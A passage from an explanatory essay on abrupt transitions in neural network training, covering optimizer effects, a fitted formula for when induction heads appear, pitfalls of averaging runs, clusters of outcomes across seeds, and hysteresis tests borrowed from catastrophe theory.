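Developers have already used Muon for large models, including DeepSeek-V4. Adam, the long-standing default, also escapes saddles differently from gradient descent, and it too failed on the unseen skip. In diagonal linear networks, a common simplification of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient behaves exactly like spectral gradient descent. The simplest version of the saddle theory is therefore a doubtful explanation for sudden changes in language models trained with Adam.

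The product model from the combined-parts view suggests that some sharpness might remain even if a, b and c follow only the signs of their gradients. Each then grows in a straight line from 0.1 to 1, regardless of the others. This removes the feedback that caused most of the plateau and leaves only the modest sharpening from multiplication. This case would fit the combined-parts view best, because the parts themselves grow gradually.

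But the calculation assumes exact gradients. In a small batch, random noise can be much larger than a tiny gradient, so the measured gradient has the right sign only slightly more often than the wrong one. The part's average speed then depends on the size of the gradient again, which restores some of the feedback. This could help explain why induction heads form quickly under Adam, but it is a conjecture.

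The evidence does not yet show whether the transition widths measured in Pythia carry over to models trained with Muon or whether Muon makes the transitions more gradual. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test larger models, and each of their experiments takes only minutes on a single GPU. A direct test would be to train one small language model with each optimizer, from the same initial weights and on the same data, and compare how long the induction heads take to form.

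### Predicting when induction heads appear

Data and batch settings affect induction heads in more than one way. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small GPT-2 models on web text while varying the batch size B, the number of sequences per update, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. They fitted three straight segments to each model's best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset. Across 35 models, including six from Pythia, the number of updates before onset was approximately

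U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, this gives about 400 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size makes the heads start forming 23% earlier when measured in updates, but 55% later when measured in tokens.

Model size made no significant difference, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But all six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, so for the largest models the formula has been checked at only one combination of the two. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the known number of tokens per update, which varied widely between models. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77–93% of the variation in the number of updates. Three seeds for each of six settings gave similar onsets, with standard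 deviations of roughly 2–16%.

These results don't show that the heads form abruptly. The three-segment fit finds a first bend even in a gentle curve, and the formula could be equally accurate if every transition were ten times as wide. The team therefore measured the slope after the onset separately. Batch size moved the onset but had no clear effect on the slope. Raising the share of text chunks that contained a repeated token pair steepened the slope but had no statistically significant effect on the onset. An effect on the onset is quite possible, since the correlation was −0.64 over only seven settings. Longer contexts made the onset earlier and the slope steeper, presumably because they supply more tokens per update and more repetitions. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

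The steepness of the transition therefore depends partly on the data. To find out what kind of repetition matters, the team defined two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of positions at which a token has already occurred in the context.
- Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

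The team trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. The heads formed only above a boundary, which is approximately

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability must be at least about 16% when repeats make up 90% of positions, and about 89% when they make up 1%. Reliability matters more than frequency, so two corpora with the same number of repeated pairs can have different outcomes. This boundary separates finished models with induction heads from those without, so even a sharp boundary would be compatible with slow formation during training.

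### Averaging and aligning runs

Averaging training curves across seeds can hide a sharp transition. Suppose each run completes its transition in 100 steps, and the midpoints are spread evenly between steps 2,000 and 6,000. The average then has a transition width of about 3,200 steps, even though every run changed quickly. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokking experiments, the spread was larger still, at more than 14,000 steps. Averaging individual heads across runs is even less useful, since the heads that took over followed no common pattern across the ten pythia-410m runs.

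The simplest remedy is to plot every run separately. Another is to shift the curves so that their transitions coincide. *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995) did this in a study of how children learn that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. In 11 computer sessions over seven months, 24 of 101 children showed a sharp rise in correct answers. The researchers aligned these children's records at the rise and fitted a step plus a straight-line trend. Together these explained 88% of the variation, and the step accounted for nearly all of that.

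That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they chose these children for their sharp rises and then aligned the records at those rises. Even if learning were gradual, aligning noisy records at their largest increases would line up chance upward fluctuations and make the learning look more abrupt. For networks, an easy safeguard is to locate each run's transition with half of the test questions and plot the score on the other half.

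### Two clusters of runs

With enough seeds, a researcher can also look at how the scores are distributed, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* does for networks of different sizes. In one task, 200 networks per size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly because a growing share of runs succeeded. Between two layers and three, however, successful runs appeared suddenly.

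The team found similar clusters in a language model. 80 times, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and continued training on news mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most networks scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every network scored around 25% or higher.

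The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. They were unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001) according to Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest single-peaked one. The distribution of losses on the general training text had only one peak, so the clusters were specific to the skill.

Two clusters with few runs between them show that intermediate results are rare among finished networks. They don't show that any run crossed the gap quickly, because these are final scores and each run could have taken most of training to reach its cluster. To learn about speed, the researcher has to score all the runs at one checkpoint while the transition is under way in some of them. If the midpoints are evenly spread, then well inside that period

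share of runs between 10% and 90% = transition width / spread of midpoints

If the transitions of 200 runs are spread over 4,000 steps, a transition width of 100 steps would leave about five runs partway through at a given checkpoint, and a width of 2,000 steps would leave about 100. Counting these runs therefore gives a rough estimate of the width even when checkpoints are far apart. The score should be continuous, such as the logit, because the threshold in accuracy can create two clusters by itself.

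In a third task from the same paper, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules disagree, a network that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, and some scored 0%. The same task can therefore produce mixed strategies in small networks and a single dominant strategy in larger ones, although the outputs don't show whether the other rule still coexists with the dominant one inside the network.

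### Reversing the change

A smooth but fast acceleration can also produce a jump or two clusters. Developmental psychologists faced this objection too, and looked for stricter tests in catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes in a setting can cause jumps in behaviour. Raijmakers and Molenaar credit these tests to a 1992 paper by van der Maas and Molenaar in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (2004). The eight signs on the list include two-peaked scores, missing intermediate values and hysteresis, in which a change reverses at a different point from where it began. Van der Maas and Molenaar regard hysteresis as much stronger evidence than a jump or two peaks, because ordinary acceleration doesn't produce it.

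The product model has all three signs if we add a penalty on large weights:

L = ½(1 − abc)² + (β/2)(a² + b² + c²)

When all three weights equal x, the gradient of the loss is zero at x = 0 and wherever β = x − x⁴. Since x − x⁴ is at most about 0.47, the only solution for any larger penalty β is x = 0. With two weights instead of three, the best product is 1 − β. The table shows the product of the weights after training settles at each penalty, first as β rises and then as β falls from 1.

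| Penalty β | Two weights, rising or falling | Three weights, rising | Three weights, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-weight network loses and regains its ability at the same penalty. The three-weight network loses it at a penalty of 0.47 and doesn't regain it until the penalty falls to about the size of the random disturbances in its weights. The product of its weights never settles between 0 and 0.25. At a penalty of 0.2, the product ends at zero in runs whose weights all start below about 0.2 and reaches 0.78 in the others, which would give two clusters across seeds.

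The test needs a setting that the researcher can change in both directions, such as a penalty or the mix of data, because nobody can run training backwards. The researcher also has to repeat the sweep more slowly. Any network lags behind a fast change, but in a smooth system the lag shrinks as the sweep slows.

The test is difficult even in children. Van der Maas and Molenaar rolled a ball of clay into longer and longer sausages and back again, asking 65 children each time whether the weight had changed. Most answered correctly throughout, and only a few switched their answers in the expected way. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

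Researchers have tried some of these tests on networks, with mixed results. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests based on catastrophe theory to a small network learning which way a balance scale tips, and found no evidence of stage transitions. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) also reports a negative result. Its networks reconstruct flames from laser measurements. When the team changed the strength of a penalty halfway through training, the networks ended up in the same place as those trained with the new value throughout. But the team made only one such change per run, and nothing suggests that a transition lay between the values they used.

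In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) looked in a better place by raising a penalty on the weights until their networks stopped learning anything useful. They report hysteresis, but they compared gradual increases in the penalty with fresh training runs, which is less conclusive than raising the penalty and lowering it again. They attribute the discontinuous transition to networks with one hidden layer in the abstract, but to deeper networks in the main text. The calculation above agrees with the main text, since two weights in a row correspond to one hidden layer and three correspond to two hidden layers.

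*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) studies models that generate data by moving at random towards states they assign low energy. It takes saved checkpoints from around a transition, gradually raises and then lowers an outside push on those states, and repeats this loop at several speeds. Because the weights stay fixed, the loop tests whether a checkpoint has separate stable states, not whether training itself would reverse.

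Chen and colleagues' BERT experiments come closer to answering that question, because the final network depended on when they lifted their penalty, but they didn't sweep the penalty up and down. A researcher could run a cleaner test with ungrokking, by shrinking a network's training set until the network no longer generalises, then enlarging the set again and checking whether generalisation returns at the size where it was lost.
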